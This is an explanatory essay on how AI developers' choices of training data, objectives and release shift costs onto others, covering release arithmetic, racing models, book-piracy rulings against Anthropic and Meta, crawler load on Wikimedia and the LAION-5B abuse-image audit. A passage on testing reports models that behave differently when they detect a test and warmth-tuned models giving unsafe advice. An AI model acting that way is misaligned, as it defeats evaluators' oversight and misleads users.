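# How AI companies' choices of training data, objectives and release push costs onto other people

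## How a developer's decisions produce costs that others bear

A developer's choices largely determine how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves. The developer is the company that builds the system, whether or not it also offers it to the public. It picks the data the system learns from, sets what training rewards, and decides when and in what form to release the system. The developer usually collects the revenue, but some of the harm falls on users, on the workers who prepare the data, and on third parties, who neither built the system nor chose to use it.

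In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. The textbook case is a factory that saves money by emptying waste into a river, so that people downstream bear part of the cost of its product. Internalising such a cost means making the decision-maker bear it, which taxes, lawsuits and safety rules can do with varying success.

### From data to release

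The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that over 100 experts helped guide, divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers collect data, train a model on it, refine the model, build it into a product, release the product, and then monitor and update it. In practice the stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages.

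To build a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, developers and data workers gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, clean them, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. People also label data by hand, for instance by marking what a picture shows or which of two answers is better, and developers may contract this work out to other countries. The developer decides which sources to use and how strictly to filter them, and these choices can harm the people whose writing, photographs or personal details it takes, and the workers who have to look at the worst of the material. Outsiders can seldom check these choices because companies usually disclose little about their training data. Bengio and colleagues grant that secrecy can protect trade secrets and security, but add that it can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed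 work. Filtering also affects what the finished system can do, and they cite research in which filtering the data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats.

The developer chooses an optimisation target, a quantity to maximise or predict as accurately as possible, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve performance on it. In the first stage, pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second stage, post-training, the developer often scores the model's answers and trains it to make higher-scoring answers more likely. This score, called a reward signal, may reflect human raters' preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the answer is right.

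Targets like these are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the developer wants. A developer that trains a model to predict the next word wants a product that gives accurate and helpful answers, and Bengio and colleagues note that the two aims "only partially align". The developer chooses the proxy, but the mismatch first affects users, who receive the answers. It also affects third parties when a bank, hospital or employer uses the system to make decisions about them.

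Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets a specification that they wrote themselves, and they decide what result is good enough. Their tests miss some failures. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models did. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. A good test score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears, and the harm from failures that tests miss falls on the people who encounter them.

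Deployment means putting the system to use where it affects real people, including in trials outside the laboratory. The developer chooses the release date, the audience and the safeguards, which are filters, refusal rules, monitors and other measures meant to prevent harmful behaviour. It can keep the model on its own servers and give customers access over the internet, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove their safeguards more easily. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) treats the type of access as a multiplier on expected harm. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the developer's own interface, below 1 for restricted access, and can be above 1 for published weights. At this stage, the people at risk include anyone the system reaches, even those who have never heard of it.

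One company rarely makes all of these decisions. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) maps a supply chain in which some firms provide chips and data centres, others data, others models, and others the application that a customer sees. It lists "dispersed responsibility" among the ways such chains cause harm. A person injured by an application may be dealing with a firm that did not train the model, and the firm that trained it may have bought its data from someone else.

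### A simple release model

A little arithmetic shows how splitting the gain from the harm changes a decision. Suppose a developer gains *b* by releasing a system. With probability *p* the release causes harm worth *H*, and the developer expects to pay only a share *s* of that harm. It releases when

*b* > *s* · *p* · *H*

If the developer had to bear the whole harm, the test would be *b* > *p* · *H*. The two tests give different results whenever *b* lies between their right-hand sides.

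As an invented example, suppose *b* is $50m, *p* is 2%, *H* is $5bn and *s* is 20%. The expected harm is 2% of $5bn, or $100m. The developer counts only a fifth of that, $20m, which is less than its $50m gain, so it releases. If we count only the developer's gain and the harm, the release leaves the world $50m worse off on average. But in 98 cases out of 100, nothing goes wrong and the release looks like a good decision.

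Suppose the developer could take a precaution, such as a longer test or a better filter, that costs $30m and halves *p*. The precaution would prevent $50m of expected harm, so it is worth its cost. But the developer would save only a fifth of that, or $10m, so it does not buy the precaution. A developer that intends to release either way buys it only if *s* is at least 60%, because its own saving then covers the $30m cost.

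A release can also benefit other people. Users often get more from a product than they pay for it, and people who never use it may gain from cheaper services or faster research. If this release brings $80m of outside benefit, the total gain is $130m against $100m of expected harm, so releasing it would be better for society overall. The table shows the choices using these numbers.

| Choice | Developer's expected result | Developer's gain minus all costs and harm | Same, with $80m of outside benefit |
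|---|---|---|---|
| No release | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Release without the precaution | +$30m | −$50m | +$30m |
| Release with the precaution | +$10m | −$30m | +$50m |

The reply justifies the release but not the decision to skip the precaution. Taking the precaution would still have left everyone together $20m better off. The reply also complicates the remedy, because a developer with $50m to gain stops releasing once *s* passes 50%, before it would pay for the precaution, and society then loses a product worth having. A rule that required the precaution and left *s* alone would do better here, since the developer would still make $10m, but whoever wrote the rule would have to know that the precaution exists and works.

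Benefits to others can even be large enough that companies release models too slowly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models competing developers that each release four to six times a year, the rate of the leading developers, and finds that a planner acting for society would release more often. The model sets the cost of a release as a percentage of the developers' revenue, so it mainly covers the benefits of release. Where *p* · *H* is large, a planner might well choose differently.

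The harm side is simplified as well. For deliberate misuse, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* breaks expected harm into the number of attempts in a year, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without the AI system. The subtraction matters because a developer should not be held responsible for fraud that would have happened anyway. But the result is easy to dispute, because nobody observes the world without the system, and a developer that wants to release has an incentive to favour a low estimate of the added harm.

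Legal rules partly explain why *s* might be as low as 20%, and much of the rest depends on whether anyone can show who caused the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, which places a harmful order and repeats it forty times before anyone checks. A seller's web page, the software that retrieved the page, the model that followed it, the authority to buy that someone gave the agent, and a slow review schedule all contributed. Without a record of each step, nobody can work out how to divide liability for the harm. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about harm that is diffuse or delayed. Their example of harm to third parties is fake intimate imagery, whose victims suffer psychological and social harm that isn't counted in the cost of making the product.

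### Competition and the cost of delay

Precautions take time as well as money. Suppose the $30m precaution also delays the release by two months, and a rival takes $15m of business in that time. The precaution now costs the developer $45m, and *s* would have to reach 90% before it paid for itself. But the rival gains the $15m that the developer loses, so competition has raised the precaution's cost to the developer without raising its cost to society.

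Bengio and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between speed and safety. A company that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less careful one, and governments that see AI as a strategic asset face a similar choice when competing with other countries. Bengio and colleagues are rightly cautious here, because they are summarising arguments and models more than measurements.

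*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals, either of which could be first to deploy a very powerful system. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *q* the chance that deployment goes safely, *f* the follower's share of the prize, *I* the leader's cost and *D* the damage that a disaster does to each of them. The leader expects (1 − *f*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*, and the follower expects *fqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*. When a company compares the two positions, *D* cancels, so the severity of the disaster doesn't affect its choice to go first. If the leader must also put up a sum of its own, *B*, which it forfeits in a disaster, leading is worthwhile only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *q*)*B*) / (*q*(1 − 2*f*)), so a larger *B* discourages deployment. *D* cancels only on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. A company that could prevent the disaster by staying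 out would have to take *D* into account.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model to estimate the size of these forces. In the model, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake, so each of three equal laboratories counts only a third of the danger it creates, and none counts losses outside the industry. The three race through a period of very fast AI progress in 18 months. A common rule set in their joint interest would extend that period to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Gan attributes 65% of that gap to competition for the prize and the rest to the shared danger, though competition's share falls to 44% if the probability at full speed is 25%.

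Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then tuned the strength of competition until the modelled laboratories chose to race that fast. The comparison between policies is more useful than the dates. When one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down by less, and the industry gains much less safety than it would if the same rule bound every laboratory.

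Evidence on how people behave in such races is thinner. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them forward one step. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their own risk of a setback, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would matter, but the data supported neither prediction. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the most robust predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Evidence for the effect of falling behind was weaker. In the fullest analysis, it was statistically significant only when the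 researchers also accounted for first-round choices. Players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment tests the effect of rivalry but not how people treat a risk that falls on strangers.

Companies cite competition as a reason to loosen their rules. In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped a policy commitment to pause if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. Anthropic (2026) wrote that tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate was against regulation, and that some of the stricter requirements were "very hard to meet unilaterally". The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors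 are blazing ahead". These stated reasons don't prove that competition forced the change, since any company has an interest in blaming its rivals for a change that also suits it.

An agreement among all the leading companies would answer the complaint about acting alone. Six of them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a one-page accord at the White House in September 2026. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it asks for four layers of checks, including reviews by outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. The accord is voluntary, and Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company gains as much from hurrying as before.

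Competition can also push towards caution. Anthropic says that within months of its first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a reason to expect more of this in some markets. In the paper's analysis, one company supplies an AI model to several firms that compete for customers, such as travel agencies running chatbots. Errors cost those firms money through lost reputation or penalties, so a firm that reduces its errors lowers its costs and wins business from the others. Competition makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the supplier may spend too little because it collects only part of the value its safety work creates. The analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, and it assumes that the firms pay for accidents. That assumption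 is plausible when the person harmed is a customer who can leave, but much less so when it is a third party who has no business to withdraw.

### Whom experts hold responsible

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries who is exposed to the risks of AI and who should deal with them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 participants completed them all. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts judged each of the 24 risks.

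For every risk, the experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 for vulnerability and for responsibility. Members of the public and others subject to AI decisions got median scores of 4 or 5 for vulnerability on nearly every risk, and 2 or 3 for responsibility on most. Developers of general-purpose AI got 4 or 5 for responsibility and typically 3 or 4 for vulnerability. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also got high scores for responsibility. Saeri and colleagues see this as moral hazard (taking more risk because someone else bears the consequences), since a developer that slows down bears the loss itself while everyone benefits from the added safety. The experts also estimated a 16.6% chance that, without new measures, competition between developers or states would lead to catastrophe by 2030, for example more than a million deaths or $100bn in losses. With practical, cost-effective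 measures, the estimate fell to 7%.

The probabilities deserve less weight than the pattern. Some participants had nominated themselves, 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The survey also defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a developer may score 5 because it is best placed to fix a problem, even if it is not at fault for a particular injury.

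### Three degrees of knowledge

Fault depends a good deal on what the developer knew. Suppose a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine. If the error came from an interaction between two drugs that no researcher had yet described, nobody foresaw the harm. If the patient wrote in Spanish, as a third of the chatbot's users do, and the company had tested it only in English, a careful developer would have foreseen the harm, but this one did not look. If a tester had reported the dosage errors, and a manager read the report and launched on schedule, the developer was warned of the harm and accepted it.

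Only the last version shows a willingness to let other people be harmed. The untested Spanish chatbot may be just as deadly, and a court may hold the company liable for it, but carelessness is a different failing from deciding to go ahead despite a warning. The warning also has to reach someone with the power to act on it. In a large company, one engineer's worry may never reach that person, and a general remark that AI can make mistakes is not a warning about dosages.

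A developer with a low *s* may not look for dangers, because it has less to gain from finding them. Suppose the 2% chance of disaster in the invented release is an average: there is a one-in-five chance that the system has a flaw that makes disaster 10% likely, and otherwise it is safe. A test would show whether the flaw exists. With the flaw, expected harm is $500m. At *s* = 20%, the developer would count $100m of that, more than its $50m gain, and would hold the system back, so the test is worth up to $10m to it. If *s* is below 10%, the developer would release the system whatever the test found, so the test is worth nothing to it. It then never learns of the flaw, and can truthfully say afterwards that nobody warned it.

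What a company knew is the hardest part of a case for outsiders to prove. Plaintiffs may allege that executives ignored a warning, but that remains one side's claim until a court rules or the documents come out. Dated messages that show the warning, who received it and the decision that followed are much stronger evidence, as is an admission by the company. The size of the harm doesn't show what the company knew, because a flaw nobody knew about can cause a disaster, and a developer can knowingly accept a risk that never causes harm.

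## Copied books and crawled websites as training data

Anthropic and Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama models, each downloaded large collections of pirated books, although they could have bought many of the same titles. Judges' orders in two lawsuits over books, one involving each company, quote internal messages about how the companies got their training data.

### Why developers want books

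Much of the text that language models learn from comes from crawlers, programs that copy web pages and follow their links to other pages. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), about two-thirds of the data for the first two Llama models came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that crawls the web and gives away the results. A crawl is cheap for the developer, but its writing varies widely in quality, and it can include illegal images.

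Books are longer and better edited than most web pages. Because a book has a consistent style and structure over hundreds of pages, training on books helps a model keep track of long texts. One Meta employee called books the "best resources we can think of", and another wrote that it was "really important for us to get books data ASAP".

A developer can license books by paying the rights holders for permission to train on them. It can also buy print copies and scan them, which requires dealing only with booksellers, or it can train without books. In *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the main ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models on no books at all if it had spent more on staff writers, engineers and computing.

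### How Anthropic built its library

Anthropic first collected pirated books and later turned to print copies. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". In early 2021, within weeks of the company's founding, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books. That June he took at least five million copies from Library Genesis, or LibGen, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. Alsup wrote that Mann or the company knew each time that the copies were pirated. The total came to more than seven million, though some titles appeared several times, including *The Herd*, a novel by the lead plaintiff, Andrea Bartz, of which the library held five copies.

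Anthropic later became less keen to train on pirated books "for legal reasons", but it kept them. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, then let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had continued, since another large technology company soon signed one with a major publisher. Instead, Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

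The messages are good evidence that Anthropic knew where its books came from, but no jury ever weighed that evidence. Anthropic had asked for judgment before trial, so Alsup accepted the authors' version of the facts on the pirated copies.

### The ruling on training and piracy

The case depended on fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. Copying is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

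Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025 Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use. He compared training to a person reading great books and then writing new ones, and the authors did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their work. He ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, for the narrower reason that each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and destroyed.

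Alsup ruled that keeping a pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic had built the library as a permanent collection, never trained on some of the books, and kept copies even after deciding not to train on them again. The company argued that it used the books only for training, and that this excused the steps leading up to it. It also argued that it could have borrowed books from a library or bought them second-hand without owing the authors anything. Alsup replied that it had done neither when it took the pirated copies. He quoted Anthropic's concession in court that letting anyone with a research purpose take any textbook "would destroy the academic publishing market".

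Alsup ordered a trial on damages for the pirated copies. He wrote that buying a book later would not cancel the company's liability for taking it earlier, though it might affect the amount of damages.

### What the settlement cost Anthropic

The two sides settled for $1.5bn, so the trial never took place. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025 and has since retired. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the deal covers more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes it as the largest known settlement of a US copyright case. Martínez-Olguín rejected objections that the settlement was too small. She also rejected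 objections that the lawyers were getting too much, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training.

The $1.5bn settlement works out at about $3,100 for each of the 482,000 books before legal fees, compared with an assumed $20 to buy and scan a print copy. US law allows copyright damages from $750 a work up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful, which suggests why Anthropic preferred to settle. Alsup's order put Anthropic's revenue at over $1bn a year. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it was $17bn, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

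| Yardstick | Amount | The $1.5bn settlement by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One print copy of each covered book, at $20 | $9.6m | About 156 times as much |
| Seven million print copies, at $20 | $140m | About 11 times as much |
| Minimum damages, at $750 a book | $362m | About 4 times as much |
| Maximum damages, at $150,000 a book | $72bn | About 2% |
| Yearly revenue in the 2025 order | Over $1bn | Up to 18 months of revenue |
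| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $17bn | About 8 days of revenue |

The settlement cost far more than buying the books would have, but a developer deciding whether to pirate books doesn't know whether it will ever have to pay. If piracy saves $140m and risks a $1.5bn bill, it is cheaper on average whenever the chance of having to pay is below about 9%.

That sum also omits the value of having the books early. Anthropic had millions of books by mid-2021 and did not start buying print copies in bulk until 2024. If that head start was worth more than about $1.36bn to the company, piracy paid off even after the settlement. Nobody has measured its value, and other text might have served nearly as well. But with revenue at $17bn a quarter, the head start would need to account for only a small part of the company's growth to be worth that much.

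Anthropic's settlement also covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits. An author whose book Anthropic took from the pirated collections gets nothing if it wasn't registered in time.

### Meta's decision to use pirated books

Meta first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100m. But publishers generally did not hold the right to license books for AI training, because individual authors had kept it, and no organisation sold such licences on the authors' behalf. Some publishers apparently ignored Meta's approaches, and only one proposed a price.

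In October 2022, Meta downloaded LibGen to test whether its books would improve Llama. If they did, Meta planned to license those books or similar ones. But in spring 2023, after the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, Meta decided to train on the pirated copies. The *Kadrey* order records that the question reached him but quotes no reply. Staff confirmed that LibGen contained most of the books available from certain publishers Meta had been negotiating with, and the company dropped its licensing efforts. In early 2024, it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of several pirate libraries.

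Cost alone doesn't explain the decision. Meta forecast that generative AI would bring in between $460bn and $1.4tn over ten years, and $100m is about 0.02% of the lower figure. Licensing would have taken time and many separate negotiations, while Meta already had the pirated files on its computers.

### Why Meta won

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for the company two days after Alsup's decision. He agreed that training was highly transformative, but he considered harm to the market for the books the most important of the four fair use factors. The authors had failed to prove such harm.

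The authors argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books. Neither side's expert got it to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books, even with prompts designed to extract the text. The authors also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria called this circular, because anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a possible fee for that copying. If such fees counted as market harm, the owner would win on this factor every time.

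Chhabria thought a third argument, market dilution, was much stronger. A model that has learned from books can help people produce vast numbers of competing books, which take sales from the originals without copying a sentence. He expected famous novelists to lose little. Writers of romance novels, gardening guides or lesser-known biographies might lose a lot, and a new author might never sell enough to keep writing. If fewer people can earn a living from writing, fewer books get written, and copyright exists to prevent that loss.

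The plaintiffs had barely argued that books written with Llama would reduce their sales. Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no visible effect on their sales soon afterwards, and they offered no data in reply. They would have had to show that Llama could write competing books, that readers would buy those books instead of theirs, and how many sales they would lose. They would also have had to compare that loss with the sales they would lose to a model that had never trained on copyrighted books. Nobody can observe that hypothetical case, so the comparison would have been hard even for well-prepared plaintiffs.

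Chhabria wrote that his decision did not make Meta's training lawful. The ruling bound only thirteen authors, who had "made the wrong arguments". He also left open their claim that Meta had passed pirated books on to other people by using file-sharing software that uploads as well as downloads by default.

The two judges disagreed about competition and piracy. Alsup thought authors had no more right to complain about competition from Claude than about schoolchildren learning to write well. Chhabria replied that one person with a language model can produce countless books in a fraction of the time. On piracy, Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose, training, and found them fair. Alsup treated Anthropic's library as a separate use and found it unfair. The rulings differ partly because Anthropic kept copies for general use, but Alsup also doubted that pirating a book on sale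 in shops could ever be fair, even if the developer trained on it immediately and then deleted it.

### The first appeals ruling on AI training

On 29 September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, a start-up. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), it was the first US appeals court ruling on fair use in AI training. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose headnotes summarise points of law in court opinions. Ross used headnotes to train a rival search engine. The ABA Journal reported that the trial judge's February 2025 ruling covered 2,243 of them.

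The appeals court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. It also stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, the kind that writes new text. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* found that copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, titled his article on the decision *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). The Authors Alliance, which favours broader fair use, objects to the ruling. In its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few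 ways to express an idea.

The decision is most relevant to AI products that do the same job as the material they learned from. The trial judge had found that Ross took the headnotes to make it easier to build a competitor to Westlaw. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes that Ross conceded at the appeal hearing that its product and Westlaw were "at some level" the same to a user. In April 2026 the Third Circuit had found that UpCodes, a website, probably made fair use of building standards when it republished them after they became law, partly because the standards' owner had not proved that it lost business. A news chatbot that answers questions from newspaper articles looks closer to Ross than a general assistant that learned grammar from novels does. But the ruling doesn't bind courts in California, where Anthropic and Meta were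 sued.

Ross had already closed in 2021, citing the cost of litigation. Anthropic paid $1.5bn and kept growing, so the threat of a lawsuit may deter a small company much more than a large one.

### Whether authors have lost anything they were owed

Developers argue that if training is fair use, authors have lost nothing they were owed. Copyright gives authors control over copies of their text, but no claim on everything that someone learns from it. A novelist who reads a hundred thrillers and then writes a better one may take sales from all of them, but owes their authors no more than the price of the books.

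When a new bakery draws customers from an old one, the old baker loses money, but the new baker and the customers gain. Economists usually treat the old baker's loss differently from the harm caused by a factory polluting a river, because it moves money between people without making them poorer overall. On that view, a fee for training would transfer money from developers to authors without correcting any waste.

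Both judges agreed with the developers that authors were not entitled to payment simply because developers might buy training licences. Anthropic also told Alsup that negotiating licences would cost more than it expected to gain from them, and Meta's experience with publishers lends this some support. The price of a book can also overstate what its author lost, since authors would have received no royalties if Anthropic had bought only second-hand copies.

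Chhabria doubted that the cost of negotiation would be an obstacle for long. He wrote that companies expecting to earn billions or trillions of dollars would find a way to pay, and that publishers would start acquiring the necessary rights from authors. Market dilution answers the bakery comparison better than lost licence fees do. Readers may gain from cheaper books now, but they lose the books that discouraged authors never write, and developers lose good training text for later models. The size of that loss is still unknown, and the evidence in *Kadrey* was far too limited to measure it.

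Even if training on copyrighted books is lawful, as the developers argue, they still need a lawful way to get the books. For now, whether they are liable for using pirated copies depends on the judge. Anthropic paid $1.5bn over its pirated library, while Meta owed nothing to the thirteen authors who sued it for training on books from some of the same sources. The *Ross* case concerned a rival's headnotes and does not settle the question.

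### Who pays for crawlers

Copyright also doesn't address the cost of delivering web pages. Wikipedia's contributors already let anyone reuse their text with credit, as long as adaptations are shared on the same terms. But every download uses servers and network connections that the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, pays for largely from donations.

A large website stores copies of its popular pages in data centres near its readers. A request for an obscure page often has to go to a main data centre, which costs more. People mostly read popular pages, while crawlers request everything, including pages that almost nobody visits.

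In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025), Wikimedia Foundation staff reported that the bandwidth used for downloading images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. They attributed the growth largely to automated programs collecting material for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, so each bot page view caused about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a human one. The bot figures include search engines and other programs as well as AI crawlers, so they don't give the AI industry's exact share.

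Crawlers also use up capacity that a site keeps for busy days. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people streamed a long video of a 1980 debate from Wikimedia's servers. Network traffic doubled, and some connections were full for about an hour. Wikimedia Foundation staff wrote that their systems could normally absorb such a surge, but crawlers had already raised the everyday load.

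Crawler operators have little reason to be careful. Suppose a crawler downloads two million files of 5 megabytes each from a site that pays $0.08 for each gigabyte it sends. The download comes to 10,000 gigabytes and costs the site $800. If 20 companies do this every month, the site pays $192,000 a year. If each company fetched only the 5% of files that had changed, the bill would fall to $9,600, but the companies would have to build software to track changes, and most of the saving would go to the site. A shared crawl such as Common Crawl's also reduces the load, because the site delivers each file once instead of 20 times.

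Site owners have long used a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all pages, but compliance is voluntary. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic for millions of sites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a way for sites to charge crawlers per visit. The Wikimedia Foundation sells a separate data feed to high-volume users, and in January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among its partners. Developers who buy such a feed cover some of the cost of their own data collection. But crawlers can pose as human visitors. In October 2025 the foundation reported that much of the unusually high traffic it had counted as human that May and June came from bots built to evade detection. After correcting for them, it found that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year. It attributed the decline partly to AI tools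 that answer questions without sending readers to Wikipedia, where they might become editors or donors.

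## Harmful material in training data: LAION-5B and the Kenyan labellers

Web crawlers collect abusive pictures and writing along with everything else. Unless somebody finds and removes this material, models train on it. LAION, a German non-profit that compiled billions of links to images, relied on automatic filters, which missed more than a thousand links to images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, hired a contractor whose workers in Kenya read descriptions of abuse so that a filter could learn to recognise them.

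### How LAION compiled its dataset

An image generator learns from pictures paired with text that describes them. Writing captions for billions of pictures would be far too expensive, but many web pages already have them. Web designers often add alt-text, a short description of a picture that screen-reading software reads aloud to blind visitors.

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built *LAION-5B* by extracting image links and alt-text from Common Crawl's archive of the web. They scored each pair with CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts a picture and a text into two lists of numbers, which are similar when the text fits the picture. They discarded every English pair that scored below 0.28, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and used a slightly lower cut-off for other languages. This step removed about 90% of the 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs, the largest public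 dataset of its kind.

CLIP made the work cheap because no person had to look at the pictures. But its score only estimates how well a caption matches an image, so an abusive image with an accurate caption can pass. LAION therefore added separate safety filters. It removed images that its software judged illegal. It also tagged about 3% of the images as sexually explicit but left them in so that users could decide whether to include them. Schuhmann and colleagues warned that harmful images were likely to get through. They recommended the dataset for academic research only, and advised against using it in products without careful investigation.

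LAION published links, captions and scores, but no pictures. Anyone who wanted to train a model on the dataset had to download the pictures from the original websites, and so made a new copy of any harmful ones the filters had missed.

### The companies that used it

Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, helped fund LAION, and Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B. Google trained its first Imagen model partly on LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller dataset. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), Imagen's developers audited LAION-400M and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google never released that model and says later versions used no LAION data. The makers of Stable Diffusion published their model's weights for anyone to download.

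LAION, a non-profit, gave the data away, and companies could earn money from what they built with it. The companies could say that somebody else had compiled the data, even though LAION had warned against commercial use. Stability AI told 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B, and that another company, RunwayML, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the most widely used versions. But LAION's warning left whoever trained a model to decide whether to use the data, and a company with investors could more easily afford a thorough check than a small non-profit could.

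### What the Stanford audit found

In 2023 Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, tipped off David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online harm. US law forbids most researchers from viewing images of child sexual abuse, even to count them. Thiel therefore relied mainly on hashes, short digital fingerprints that software computes from an image. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for known abuse images, so a program can recognise these images without anyone looking at them.

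Thiel described the work to Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. Starting in about September, his team submitted links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image and compares its fingerprint with the lists. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such material, checked the matches. The team then used the confirmed matches to choose more entries to test.

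Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported 3,226 suspected entries in LAION-5B, including many hundreds of known abuse images. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of the entries, including images not previously known. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Thiel examined more than 32 million entries, about half a percent of the dataset. He had picked the entries most likely to be abusive, so scaling up his count would not give a reliable estimate of the total.

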